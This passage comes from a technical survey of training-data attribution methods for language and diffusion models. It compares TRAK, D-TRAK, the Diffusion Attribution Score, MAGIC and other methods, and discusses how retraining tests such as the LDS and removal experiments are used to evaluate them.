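| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SimpleLoRIF's filter worked best in every row, and performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The gradients came from a separate model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which is encouraging. A harder attack, spread over several turns of conversation, had a success rate 3 to 7 percentage points lower than with training on all the data.

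This result supports removing the whole group of about 188,000 examples, but it doesn't show that any one of them is dangerous. The filter removed around 40% of two subsets that consist largely of safety-related prompts, and one of the removed examples was a plain refusal of an illegal request. A refusal can resemble an unsafe response in gradient space just because both follow the same kind of prompt. Reddy and colleagues also found many failed code executions and arithmetic problems told as stories among the removed examples, but they describe these patterns as suggestive and didn't test them separately.

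### Working rules

1. Run BM25 on the same documents first. If the question is where a fact appears, its results may be all that's needed. If the question is what caused the answer, the documents that attribution ranks highly and BM25 doesn't are the ones worth testing.
2. Score a contrast where possible. Subtract the scores for a plausible wrong answer from those for the actual answer, which removes some of the influence of topic and phrasing. In *Under the Influence*, ranking by the correct sentence alone wasn't enough for reflexives or for words that need a negation.
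3. Check that the model can do the task. Near-chance accuracy leaves little to attribute.
4. Average over groups chosen before looking at the scores, and repeat the analysis without the most extreme group. Reading the top ten documents and then naming a theme makes it too easy to find one.
5. Try a second estimator on a few queries. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they want.
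6. Remove the high-scoring documents and train again, if the model is small enough or the data come from fine-tuning. Compare the result with removing equally many random documents on the same topic and equally many of BM25's picks. For a model too large to retrain, use unlearning or an extra training step, and describe the finding as the effect of that intervention.
7. Keep the conclusion at the level of the test. If removing 18,000 passages changes an answer, the passages matter as a group, and a claim about one author's document needs a test of that document.

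## Attributing images made by diffusion models

A reader can check whether a training document states a fact that a language model repeats. Generated images are harder to check because a training photograph rarely contains the generated picture. The reader can only judge whether the two look alike, which is a poor guide to whether the photograph influenced the output.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training takes an image x, picks a noise level t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random numbers ε:

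xₜ = √aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε.

The constant aₜ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. With aₜ = 0.64, for example, a pixel of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 give 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and returns a guess at the noise, ε_θ(xₜ, t). Its loss is the average squared error of that guess over noise levels and random draws:

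L(x; θ) = average of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖².

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

Diffusion models do not predict a class, so TRAK's usual output, the log-odds of the correct class, is undefined. The network instead returns 3,072 numbers for a 32 × 32 colour image. The natural quantity to attribute is the log-probability of generating the image, but it and its gradient are hard to compute. The loss L is a convenient substitute because a reweighted version of it bounds the log-probability. L is an average over noise levels, so each image needs several gradients. With 100 levels and one random draw at each, the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 need 5 million gradients.

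### Journey-TRAK: attributing one step

Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, attribute each step of the generation path separately, because different parts of a picture take shape at different steps. In one example, the chance that the finished image would show a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. Attributing those steps is a way to look for the training images that led to the horse.

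Their method, Journey-TRAK, first estimates the finished picture from the half-finished one in a single jump:

x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √aₜ.

It then adds fresh noise ε₁, …, ε_m to this estimate at the same level t and measures how well the network recovers it:

fₜ = Σⱼ ‖ε_θ(√aₜ x̂ + √(1 − aₜ) εⱼ, t) − εⱼ‖².

TRAK's formula uses the gradient of fₜ for the query and, for each training image, the gradient of its ordinary loss, averaged over random noise levels. One gradient per training image is enough because the image affects the parameters only through its loss. A full linear model of the network's output would need one gradient per pixel value.

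Before the horse had formed, the training images with the most positive scores showed horses. Once the horse was certain to appear, training images with strongly negative scores showed horses too. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that these images made some undecided details, such as a particular colour of horse, less likely. A negative score at a late step therefore doesn't mean that a training image made the subject of the picture less likely to appear.

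To test the scores, Georgiev and colleagues drew 100 random halves of CIFAR-10 and of MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and trained five models on each half. They measured the LDS at every hundredth step. On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity was competitive near the start of generation, but only Journey-TRAK predicted the effects of retraining throughout generation. They also removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring images for a picture and retrained. This changed the distribution of generated images more than removing the most similar-looking images did.

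### D-TRAK: a less justified gradient scores better

For a finished picture, the obvious approach is to use the gradient of L for both the query and the training images. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, tried this and stumbled on something better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses

φ(x) = Pᵀ∇ (average of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²)

and scores each training image by φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ. The true noise ε has disappeared from the formula. What remains is the squared length of the network's output, which nobody trained the network to make large or small.

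They compared several functions on 5,000 CIFAR images from two classes, using one trained model and 4,096 coordinates. In every row, the LDS measures how well the scores predict the ordinary loss of generated images after retraining:

| Function whose gradient is used | LDS, 10 noise levels | LDS, 100 levels | LDS, 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| Loss weighted as in the probability bound | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
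| Squared length of the output | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.239 |
| Average of the output | 0.168 | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Largest absolute value in the output | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.159 |

The gradient of the loss is worse at predicting changes in the loss than the gradient of a different function. Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation, but a comparison of the two gradients gives a clue. Let J be the table of gradients of all the network's outputs. Then

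gradient of the loss = average of 2Jᵀ(ε_θ − ε),

gradient of the squared length = average of 2Jᵀε_θ.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the second expression retains more of the information in J. They tested this with mixtures of the form Jᵀ(ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε), where η = 0.5 corresponds to the loss and η = 1 to the squared length. The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5 and rose in both directions. Even η = 0, which multiplies J by the random noise and leaves out the network's prediction, gave a higher LDS than the loss.

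The likely reason is that a well-trained network predicts the noise closely, so ε_θ − ε is a small remainder whose direction is largely accidental. Suppose the true noise is (1, −0.5), and the gradients of the network's two outputs are (1, 2) and (2, 1). A prediction of (0.9, −0.4) gives a loss gradient of (0.2, −0.2), while a prediction of (1.1, −0.4) gives (0.6, 0.6), which is at right angles to the first. The gradients of the output's squared length are (0.2, 2.8) and (0.6, 3.6), which point in almost the same direction.

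Averaging over more noise draws helps the loss more than it helps the squared length, as expected if cancellation is the problem. Going from 10 to 1,000 noise levels triples the LDS for the loss but raises it by only about half for the squared length. On a set of paintings, the loss roughly matched the squared length when it used 1,000 levels and the best checkpoint, which was not the last one. However, this requires 1,000 gradients per image, and the best checkpoint can't be identified without retraining. Something similar may happen in language models, where the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradients of well-learned tokens.

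### The Diffusion Attribution Score: change in the predicted noise

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object to the loss for a different reason. The loss measures how far the network's guess is from the true noise. Two networks can be equally far from it in different directions, in which case they have the same loss but produce different pictures. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute the distance between the two networks' guesses:

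average of ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t) − ε_θ₋ᵢ(zₜ, t)‖²,

where θ₋ᵢ stands for the parameters after retraining without image i. They linearize the predicted noise, take one Newton step as TRAK does, and get

scoreᵢ = average of ‖g(z)ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹gᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)‖².

Here g is the gradient of the predicted noise, G stacks these gradients for the training images, rᵢ is the error in the guess for image i, and hᵢ is its leverage. By this account, D-TRAK does well because it drops the true noise from the comparison, but it loses information by reducing the whole output to its length.

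A small experiment supports using the predicted noise, rather than the loss, as the output to attribute. Lin and colleagues generated 60 images, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model, and generated the images again from the same starting noise. The pixel distance between the old and new images had a correlation of 0.485 with the change in predicted noise and 0.257 with the change in loss. The correlation with predicted noise should be higher, because the model uses its predicted noise to produce the image.

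The main benchmark follows the one for D-TRAK, with the loss as the output and a single trained model for scoring. It includes two CIFAR sets and two sets from ArtBench, a collection of paintings sorted by style. For the paintings, the model is Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The figures are for generated pictures, with 32,768 coordinates and 100 noise levels unless stated:

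| Method | CIFAR-2 (5,000 images) | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | ArtBench-2 (5,000) | ArtBench-5 (12,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP features | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Journey-TRAK | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| TRAK with the training loss | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.307 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.328 |
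| Diffusion Attribution Score, 10 levels | 0.209 | 0.152 | 0.308 | 0.317 |

Journey-TRAK is at a disadvantage because its scores describe single denoising steps rather than finished images. Lin and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 benchmark used one trained network per subset, while the other benchmarks, except for one face dataset, used three. Random variation between training seeds therefore probably lowers every figure in the CIFAR-10 column.

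The methods rank in the same order when the test is to delete the images each one scores highest and retrain the model. Removing the top 1,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-2 images changed the generated images by a median pixel distance of 5.90 for TRAK, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 10.58 for the Diffusion Attribution Score.

The newest score has stronger experimental results than theoretical support. To justify testing it on the loss, Lin and colleagues argue that the change in loss equals the squared change in predicted noise because a cross term averages to zero. Their argument treats the retrained network as the optimal predictor, which implies that removing data never raises the loss, but in experiments it usually does. Treating the original network as optimal gives the change in loss the right sign, though no trained network is exactly optimal for a single image.

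Squared distances also aren't additive. If removing either of two images moves the predicted noise by 0.1 in the same direction, each image gets a score of 0.01, but removing both moves the noise by 0.2 and gives a squared distance of 0.04, twice the sum of their scores. A high LDS shows that the summed scores still rank random subsets fairly well, but they can get the size of the change wrong.

### Better curvature

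Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, looked at the other half of the formula, the matrix that TRAK inverts. When φ is a loss gradient, ΦᵀΦ is the empirical Fisher matrix. They used a Gauss–Newton matrix instead:

average over images, noise levels and draws of 2JᵀJ.

This matrix comes from linearizing the network's output and keeping the squared error exact. The true noise does not appear in it, so replacing the loss with the squared length of the output, as D-TRAK does, would leave it unchanged. But in D-TRAK, the replacement changes both the curvature matrix and the gradients, and either change could explain the better LDS.

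The two matrices also differ in how much of the parameter space they cover. The empirical Fisher matrix has one averaged gradient per image, so 5,000 images give it a rank of at most 5,000. With 32,768 coordinates, the matrix has no curvature in most directions and cannot be inverted without a ridge term. The Gauss–Newton matrix gets up to 3,072 directions from every noisy copy of every image. This difference may explain why Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when the ridge term was too small, while their own method worked with almost any sufficiently small value.

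The full Gauss–Newton matrix is far too large to store, so they approximated it layer by layer with EK-FAC and did not project the gradients. They tested this approach on generated images by retraining on random halves of the data, using the best ridge term for each method. Influence functions with the loss gradient and this curvature had a higher LDS than TRAK and D-TRAK in every setting where the loss was the target. The images that these influence functions ranked in the top 2% or 10% of the CIFAR sets were also more influential when removed. Neither this comparison nor the main one by Lin and colleagues includes the other's method, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

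The justified gradient can therefore perform better than D-TRAK's, given a good enough curvature matrix. D-TRAK's success seems to come less from using the right output function than from compensating for a poor matrix and noisy gradients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that its output function was chosen for its LDS, without theoretical justification. In their tests with EK-FAC, replacing the empirical Fisher matrix with the Gauss–Newton matrix helped only slightly, perhaps because their layer-by-layer version already avoids the limit on rank. Correcting the eigenvalues helped more.

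It is still puzzling that, even with the better matrix, the gradient of the training loss predicted changes in the probability bound better than the gradient of the bound itself. The two functions are the same sum over noise levels with different weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the loss at a higher noise level was a good substitute for the loss at a lower one, and its gradient sometimes predicted changes in the lower-level loss better than that loss's own gradient did. They also found that, even with better curvature, influence functions too often predicted that removing images would lower the loss on a generated picture, so the scores are still not reliable as numbers.

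### Numerical precision

Half-precision numbers take two bytes instead of four and keep about three significant digits. That is usually enough for an inner product, but inverting a matrix can greatly magnify the rounding error. For example, the curvature matrix with rows (1, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1) has a smaller eigenvalue of 0.0001, so its inverse multiplies the direction (1, −1) by 10,000. Half precision rounds 0.9999 to 1, and the rounded matrix has no inverse. Adding a ridge term of 0.01 in full precision makes the rounding matter much less, because the multiplier is then 99 without rounding and 100 with it.

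A projected method runs this risk if it builds ΦᵀΦ from rounded gradients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues round at a safer point, after applying the inverse curvature to each query's gradient, when they compress the result for storage. For diffusion models, storing each number at lower precision worked much better than the low-rank compression used on language models. They think this is because diffusion gradients are not close to low-rank, which is also a reason to test methods such as LoRIF before using them on an image generator. With TRAK or D-TRAK, it makes sense to compute the gradients and the matrix in full precision, then check on a few queries whether a lower-precision format changes the ranking.

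### Learning which layers to trust

In every method so far, the curvature matrix determines how much each parameter counts. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* that some parts of a network are much more useful for attribution than others. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ArtBench-2, split the adapters into 128 groups, and computed D-TRAK scores from each group alone. Scores from groups in the later half of the network, which rebuilds the image, generally had a higher LDS. Within the attention layers, which let parts of the image exchange information with each other and with the prompt, the output projections did best.

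They therefore give each group of parameters a weight and compute

score = g(z)ᵀ W K gᵢ,

where W holds the weights, g holds the method's gradient features, and K is whatever matrix the method uses, such as TRAK's inverse. Learning the weights needs no retrained models. The procedure takes the average of the highest scores for a query, divides it by the length of the whole list of scores, and adjusts the weights to make this ratio as large as possible.

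Suppose one group gives four training images the scores (3, 0, 0, 0) and another gives them (1, −1, 1, −1). With equal weights, the sums are (4, −1, 1, −1), and the top score divided by the Euclidean norm of the list is 4/√19 ≈ 0.92. Using only the first group raises this ratio to 1, so learning the weights favours that group. But the ratio would also be 1 if the first group had singled out the wrong image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the bias of the method that supplies the scores.

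Retraining tests suggest that the weights help anyway:

| Method | ArtBench-2, before and after | CIFAR-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.176 → 0.220 | 0.014 → 0.085 |
| TRAK | 0.184 → 0.222 | 0.085 → 0.106 |
| D-TRAK | 0.227 → 0.252 | 0.102 → 0.122 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.305 → 0.316 | 0.127 → 0.138 |

The simplest method gains the most on both datasets, presumably because it had no other way to discount unhelpful parameters. For the Diffusion Attribution Score, the gain is within the reported margin of error on ArtBench-2 and slightly above it on CIFAR-2. Trying learned weights adds little work, because learning them usually takes under a minute once the gradients are available.

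Separate weights can also target one aspect of a picture. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 images, each collected for a known subject, style or background, and generated pictures that combined all three. For combinations of categories not used to learn the weights, the separate weights raised the share of the top ten images that matched the subject from 19% to 51%, the style from 62% to 73%, and the background from 18% to 27%. This test measured only whether the images matched a label, and involved no retraining to check whether they caused the picture.

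### When no single image is responsible

All these methods assume that some training images matter more than others to a given picture. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested whether any single image matters at all. They measured the largest change that leaving out one unit of training data could make to a generated picture. A unit was one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist.

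Retraining for every unit would have taken far too long, so they built a generator that makes deletion easy:

1. Train several diffusion models separately, each on a different selection of the units.
2. Arrange the selections so that every unit is in the same number of models but no two units are in exactly the same ones.
3. To generate a picture, average the models' predictions at every step.
4. To delete a unit, switch off every model that saw it, and generate the picture again from the same starting noise.

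Every other unit is in the training data of at least one of the models left running, so only the chosen unit is removed completely. The number of models needed grows very slowly with the amount of data. For example, 20 models could in principle cover 184,756 units, which is the number of ways to choose 10 models out of 20.

Dai and Gifford built 24 of these generators from seven public datasets, with between 256 and 162,770 training images each. As the training set grew, the largest change from any deletion shrank, roughly as a power of the set's size. This held whether change was measured in pixels or in meaning, and whether the deletion removed a single image, a person or an artist. One generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture whose closest match in pixels was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Deleting everything by Jones left the picture largely unchanged.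 In a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, deleting everything by the painter of another picture's closest match changed that picture considerably.

Dai and Gifford found that the effect of a deletion shrank as the dataset grew, even when they divided the data into 96 units whatever its size. Each deletion then removed the same share of the data, so a shrinking share could not explain the decline. They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models to test deleting single images from sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, and found the same decline.

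In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford calls the approach "the first exact method for doing large-scale deletion efficiently". It is exact for the averaged generator, but an ordinary diffusion model is a single network in which every training image affects every parameter. Averaging could weaken the quirks that a single network learns from one image. The check on ordinary models used at most 1,024 training images, so it confirms the direction of the trend but not how small the effects become with 100,000.

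Dai and Gifford propose redundancy as the explanation. Redundancy is a problem for any method that adds up individual scores, because the sum can understate a group's importance even when each image's average effect is estimated perfectly. Averaging over random halves of the data gives the right total for two near-duplicates but not for larger groups. Suppose a feature appears in the picture as long as at least one of m training images is present. Each image's average effect is then ½ to the power m − 1, the chance that all the others are missing. For eleven images, this is about 0.001, so their scores add up to about 0.01, although deleting all eleven would change the output by 1.

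Random groups of training examples may not matter much either. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, with enough training data, the probability of generating a given picture was nearly the same whichever random half of the data they removed. The LDS can still be computed then, but it depends on the ranking of differences that are too small to be of much use.

These findings are consistent with the earlier retraining results. The tests of D-TRAK and the Diffusion Attribution Score that deleted 1,000 images removed a fifth of a small training set, and the generated images changed. Dai and Gifford say that their findings leave room for attribution to larger groups. They also used visual similarity, not gradient scores, to measure how often attribution identifies the wrong source. Exceptions exist at any scale, since even generators trained on about a billion images occasionally reproduce a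 training image almost exactly.

For a large generator, a ranked list of training images is weak grounds for crediting or paying the creator of the top-ranked image. Testing a claim about an artist or a style requires removing all of that artist's work, or all images in that style, from the training data. Attribution is more promising for a model fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand images, because the images are less redundant and retraining takes little enough compute to check the answer.

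## Checking the scores against retraining

The most direct way to check attribution scores is to retrain the model on different data and compare its outputs with the predicted ones. The LDS uses models trained on random subsets of the training set, while removal tests retrain without the highest-ranked examples. Both require many training runs, and a method that does well on one can do badly on the other.

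### Running an LDS check

Park and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the training set.
2. Train five networks on each half, with different random seeds. Keep these 500 networks separate from the ones that supply gradients for the scores or help tune them.
3. Compute the output function on every query with every network, and average the five values for each half.
4. For each query, add up the scores of the examples in each half and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs. Average the correlations over 2,000 queries.
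5. Draw 100 halves with replacement from the original 100 and recompute the LDS. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval.

The resampling in step 5 needs no further training. It has to resample the halves as well as the queries, because all the queries share the same 500 networks, so an unusual half affects every query. The way to compare two methods is to use the same resampled halves for both and compute an interval for the difference. The interval leaves out the randomness in the scores themselves, and Vary and colleagues point out that more subsets don't remove this randomness. Repeating the check with scores from a second ensemble shows how large it is.

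At the training times Park and colleagues report, training 500 half-size networks on one A100 takes about 4 hours for CIFAR-10, 73 hours for QNLI and 146 hours for ImageNet. Their main TRAK results for the same datasets took 20 minutes, 11 hours and 49 hours, so the check takes longer than the attribution.

Scores are easier to test by removing half the data than by removing a small part of it, even if they will be used for small deletions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* shows that if the subsets leave out a fraction p of the data, the variance of the summed scores is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the data is missing and 0.0099 when 1% is. The seed noise presumably stays about the same, so on CIFAR-10 the ratio of seed variance to subset variance would rise from 3.43 to about 87. With five networks per subset, even a perfect predictor would then have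 a correlation of only 0.23. A test that removes 1% of the data therefore needs either a huge number of networks or a fixed seed.

### Getting by with fewer networks

Training at least two networks per subset makes it possible to measure the seed noise and correct for it. Let s² be the variance between networks trained on the same subset, R the number of networks per subset, and v the variance of the subset averages. Seed noise contributes s²/R to v, so the corrected correlation is

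ordinary correlation × √(v/(v − s²/R)).

Suppose s² is 3.43, R is 2 and v is 2.715. Seed noise then accounts for 1.715 of v, leaving 1, so the factor is √2.715 ≈ 1.65. A measured correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by √(1 + 3.43/5) gives 0.38, which can be compared with published results that use five networks per subset. If the estimated noise equals or exceeds v, there are too few networks for a meaningful result.

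The correction applies to ordinary correlations, but the LDS is a rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert an ordinary correlation r to a rank correlation with the formula for normally distributed data, (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which turns 0.49 into about 0.48. The average conversion error was below 0.006 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of networks.

Without the correction, training more networks per subset leaves fewer subsets for the same amount of compute. Vary and colleagues' error bounds imply that halving the error takes about eight times as many networks without the correction and four times as many with it. In their tests on CIFAR-10, QNLI and WikiText-2, using two networks per subset with the correction reproduced the usual five-network LDS with 2 to 5 times fewer training runs.

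A small number of subsets also biases the rank correlation toward zero. With M subsets, the average result is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(M + 1),

where ρ is the true rank correlation and τ is the true Kendall correlation, which is usually closer to zero. For normally distributed data with ρ = 0.40, τ is about 0.27. The average result is then 0.396 with 100 subsets, 0.37 with ten and 0.34 with five. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't help, because every query has the same bias. Solving the formula for ρ gives an unbiased estimate. With this correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it on CIFAR-10. However, these subsets came from a collection with 40 networks each, so the saving may be smaller when seed noise is high.

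Someone testing a new attribution method may not need to train any evaluation networks, because Vary and colleagues have released the outputs of theirs. For CIFAR-10, they trained 40 networks on each of 300 subsets. For QNLI and WikiText-2, they trained 20 networks on each of 400 subsets. The CIFAR-10 and QNLI collections include outputs for 2,000 queries, and the WikiText-2 collection includes outputs for 481.

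### TRAK's accuracy and computing time

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels on four datasets. The times are minutes on one A100:

| Data | TRAK networks | TRAK time | TRAK LDS | Datamodel networks | Datamodel time | Datamodel LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
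| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK was more accurate in every row and 125 to 275 times faster. Datamodels can become more accurate than TRAK with more training runs, but the largest CIFAR-10 datamodels used 300,000 networks, which would take about 100 days to train on one A100 at half a minute each.

Seed noise lowers some of these scores. If the noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured apply here, removing the noise would raise TRAK's score from 0.271 to about 0.35 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.416 to about 0.42 on QNLI. Much of the gap between the two datasets would then come from seed noise in the evaluation networks. The low ImageNet score is harder to interpret without a similar measurement.

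This comparison overstates TRAK's advantage over influence functions, which had an LDS of 0.037 on CIFAR-10 and 0.114 on QNLI. Park and colleagues computed the influence functions from the last layer only, because using more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. TRAK also does badly with only the last layer. Later influence functions that approximate the curvature of every layer are much stronger competitors.

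### Agreement with datamodel weights

On CIFAR-10, TRAK's scores have a rank correlation with datamodel weights of only 0.26 with 100 networks and 0.19 with 20. In the same test, random scores had a correlation of −0.03 and no other method exceeded 0.03, so TRAK is the only method compared that clearly beats chance.

This loose agreement is more consistent with TRAK's LDS than it seems, because the LDS also measures agreement on individual examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* proves that when two lists of scores are summed over random subsets of a fixed size, the ordinary correlation between the sums equals the correlation between the original lists. If the true effects are additive, an LDS computed with ordinary correlation and no seed noise therefore equals the correlation between a method's scores and the true effects across all training examples.

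With 100 networks, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.413, or about 0.54 after correcting for seed noise. Squaring 0.54 gives 0.29, so the scores account for less than a third of the variation in the true effects. The 0.26 is lower partly because it is based on ranks among examples with nonzero datamodel weights, so a tiny weight counts as much as a large one. Errors in the datamodel weights lower it further.

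### Removing the highest-scoring examples

A removal test deletes the examples that a method ranks highest for one query, retrains the model and measures the change in output. Park and colleagues did this for CLIP models trained on MS COCO. They picked 100 image-caption pairs from the validation set, removed up to 400 training examples for each pair, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They measured the drop in the model's similarity score for each pair as a fraction of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity in the dataset.

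Removing TRAK's top 400 examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours according to CLIP lowered it by 0.11, and removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect. For one test pair, the nearest neighbour was a polar bear picture, which had a negative TRAK score. For another test pair, which showed giraffes, TRAK gave high scores to training examples with "a couple of animals" in the caption, often with no giraffe in the picture.

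This kind of test needs separate training runs for every query. Testing 100 pairs with ten runs each means training 1,000 CLIP models for each method and each number of removed examples. The 500 networks trained for an LDS check can be reused for every query and every method.

Park and colleagues also used TRAK to find brittle predictions, which change when a small part of the training set is missing. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they looked for a set of training images whose removal makes the retrained network misclassify it. TRAK with 100 networks was about as effective as datamodels fitted to 50,000. If removing 200 images changes the prediction, then 200 are enough, but if it doesn't, a better method might still find 200 that work. TRAK scores aren't in units of log-odds, so it's safer to try several set sizes than to calculate the number needed from the scores.

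TRAK could also replace datamodels in a third application. ModelDiff, a method by Shah and colleagues, compares two ways of training a model by looking for features that only one of them relies on. Using datamodels, ModelDiff had found that an image classifier trained with random cropping and flipping used spider webs to recognize spiders. Using TRAK scores led to the same finding with a hundredth of the computation.

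### Why the tests can disagree

The LDS depends on every score, while a removal test depends only on the highest-scoring examples. Suppose ten of 50,000 training images each change the output by 1, and the rest each change it by 0.05, up or down. The squared effects sum to 10 for the top ten and about 125 for the rest. A method that scores the top ten perfectly and gives every other image zero would have a correlation of √(10/135) ≈ 0.27 with the true effects. A method that gives the top ten zero and scores the rest perfectly would have a correlation of 0.96, but it would fail any test that removes its ten highest-scoring images. A removal test is therefore more useful for someone who wants to read the top proponents, and the LDS is more useful for someone who wants to predict the effect of a new data mixture.

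Choosing fine-tuning data is another test that can disagree with the LDS. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, ran both on a set of 100,000 instruction examples called FLAN. For the selection test, each method picked 1,000 examples for each of 66 tasks. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on each selection and measured the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones:

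| Method | LDS | Word overlap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | 43.0 |
| TF-IDF, which matches words | 0.025 | 49.5 |
| LoGra | 0.133 | 49.9 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.7 |
| AirRep, a trained text encoder | 0.211 | 49.7 |

Word matching was almost useless for predicting the results of retraining, but it chose fine-tuning data about as well as the other methods. Picking 1,000 examples that resemble a task evidently doesn't require accurate estimates of influence. A good result on data selection is therefore weak evidence that a method's scores measure the causal effect of training examples.

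Two measures of how accurate influence estimates are can favour different methods. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* introduces two ways to approximate MAGIC's results for many queries without a separate backward pass for each. MAGE minimizes the total squared error in the estimated influences, and SPELL maximizes an approximation of the LDS. With 100 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE had the lower relative error (16% against 78%), but SPELL had the better LDS (0.45 against 0.34).

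This is because a few queries have much larger influences than the others and dominate the total error, whereas the LDS weights every query equally. If one query's vector of influences has norm 10 and another's has norm 1, a method that gets the first vector right and misses the second entirely has a relative error of only about 10%, but its average correlation over the two queries is 0.5.

The LDS can also be low because the effects of individual training examples aren't additive, in which case no list of individual scores could do well. To check for this, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports the rank correlation for direct predictions of each subset's output next to the LDS, on the same subsets. If a predictor that allows for joint effects does much better than the additive scores, a more accurate additive method may not help much.

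### TRAK against newer methods

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, is by far the most accurate method when a small amount of data is missing. *MAGIC* reports an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 with a random 1% of the data removed, while the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicts the size of each change, whereas the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph.

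These tests hold the random seed fixed, which favours MAGIC because TRAK's ensemble estimates an average over seeds. MAGIC also gets less accurate as more data is removed, at least for image classifiers. In the 2026 follow-up, its LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, its LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. TRAK's published scores come from removing half the data and averaging over seeds, so it isn't clear how large MAGIC's advantage would be in that test.

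The number of queries usually decides which method is practical. MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on an A100 for one CIFAR-10 query, so 2,000 queries would take about three weeks. *MAGIC* estimates that TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for a single query, but their computing time hardly grows with more queries, so they should become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. With a fifth of MAGIC's backward passes, SPELL reaches an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10, half of MAGIC's score.

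Influence functions with a structured curvature matrix are the main alternative to projection when there are thousands of queries. One such method, EK-FAC, was more accurate than LoGra on GPT-2 but much slower to query. Like TRAK, EK-FAC benefits from averaging over models. Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on WikiText-2 with ten models.

STRIDE avoids parameter gradients. It learns small changes to a model's internal activations, each of which imitates the effect of extra training on one subset of the data. Applying these changes to a query gives one predicted effect per subset, and a sparse regression divides the effects among the training examples. Dagli and colleagues tested it on language models that they pretrained themselves, with 256 subsets and 500 queries:

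| Method | LDS, 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE, a general text encoder | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116.1 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

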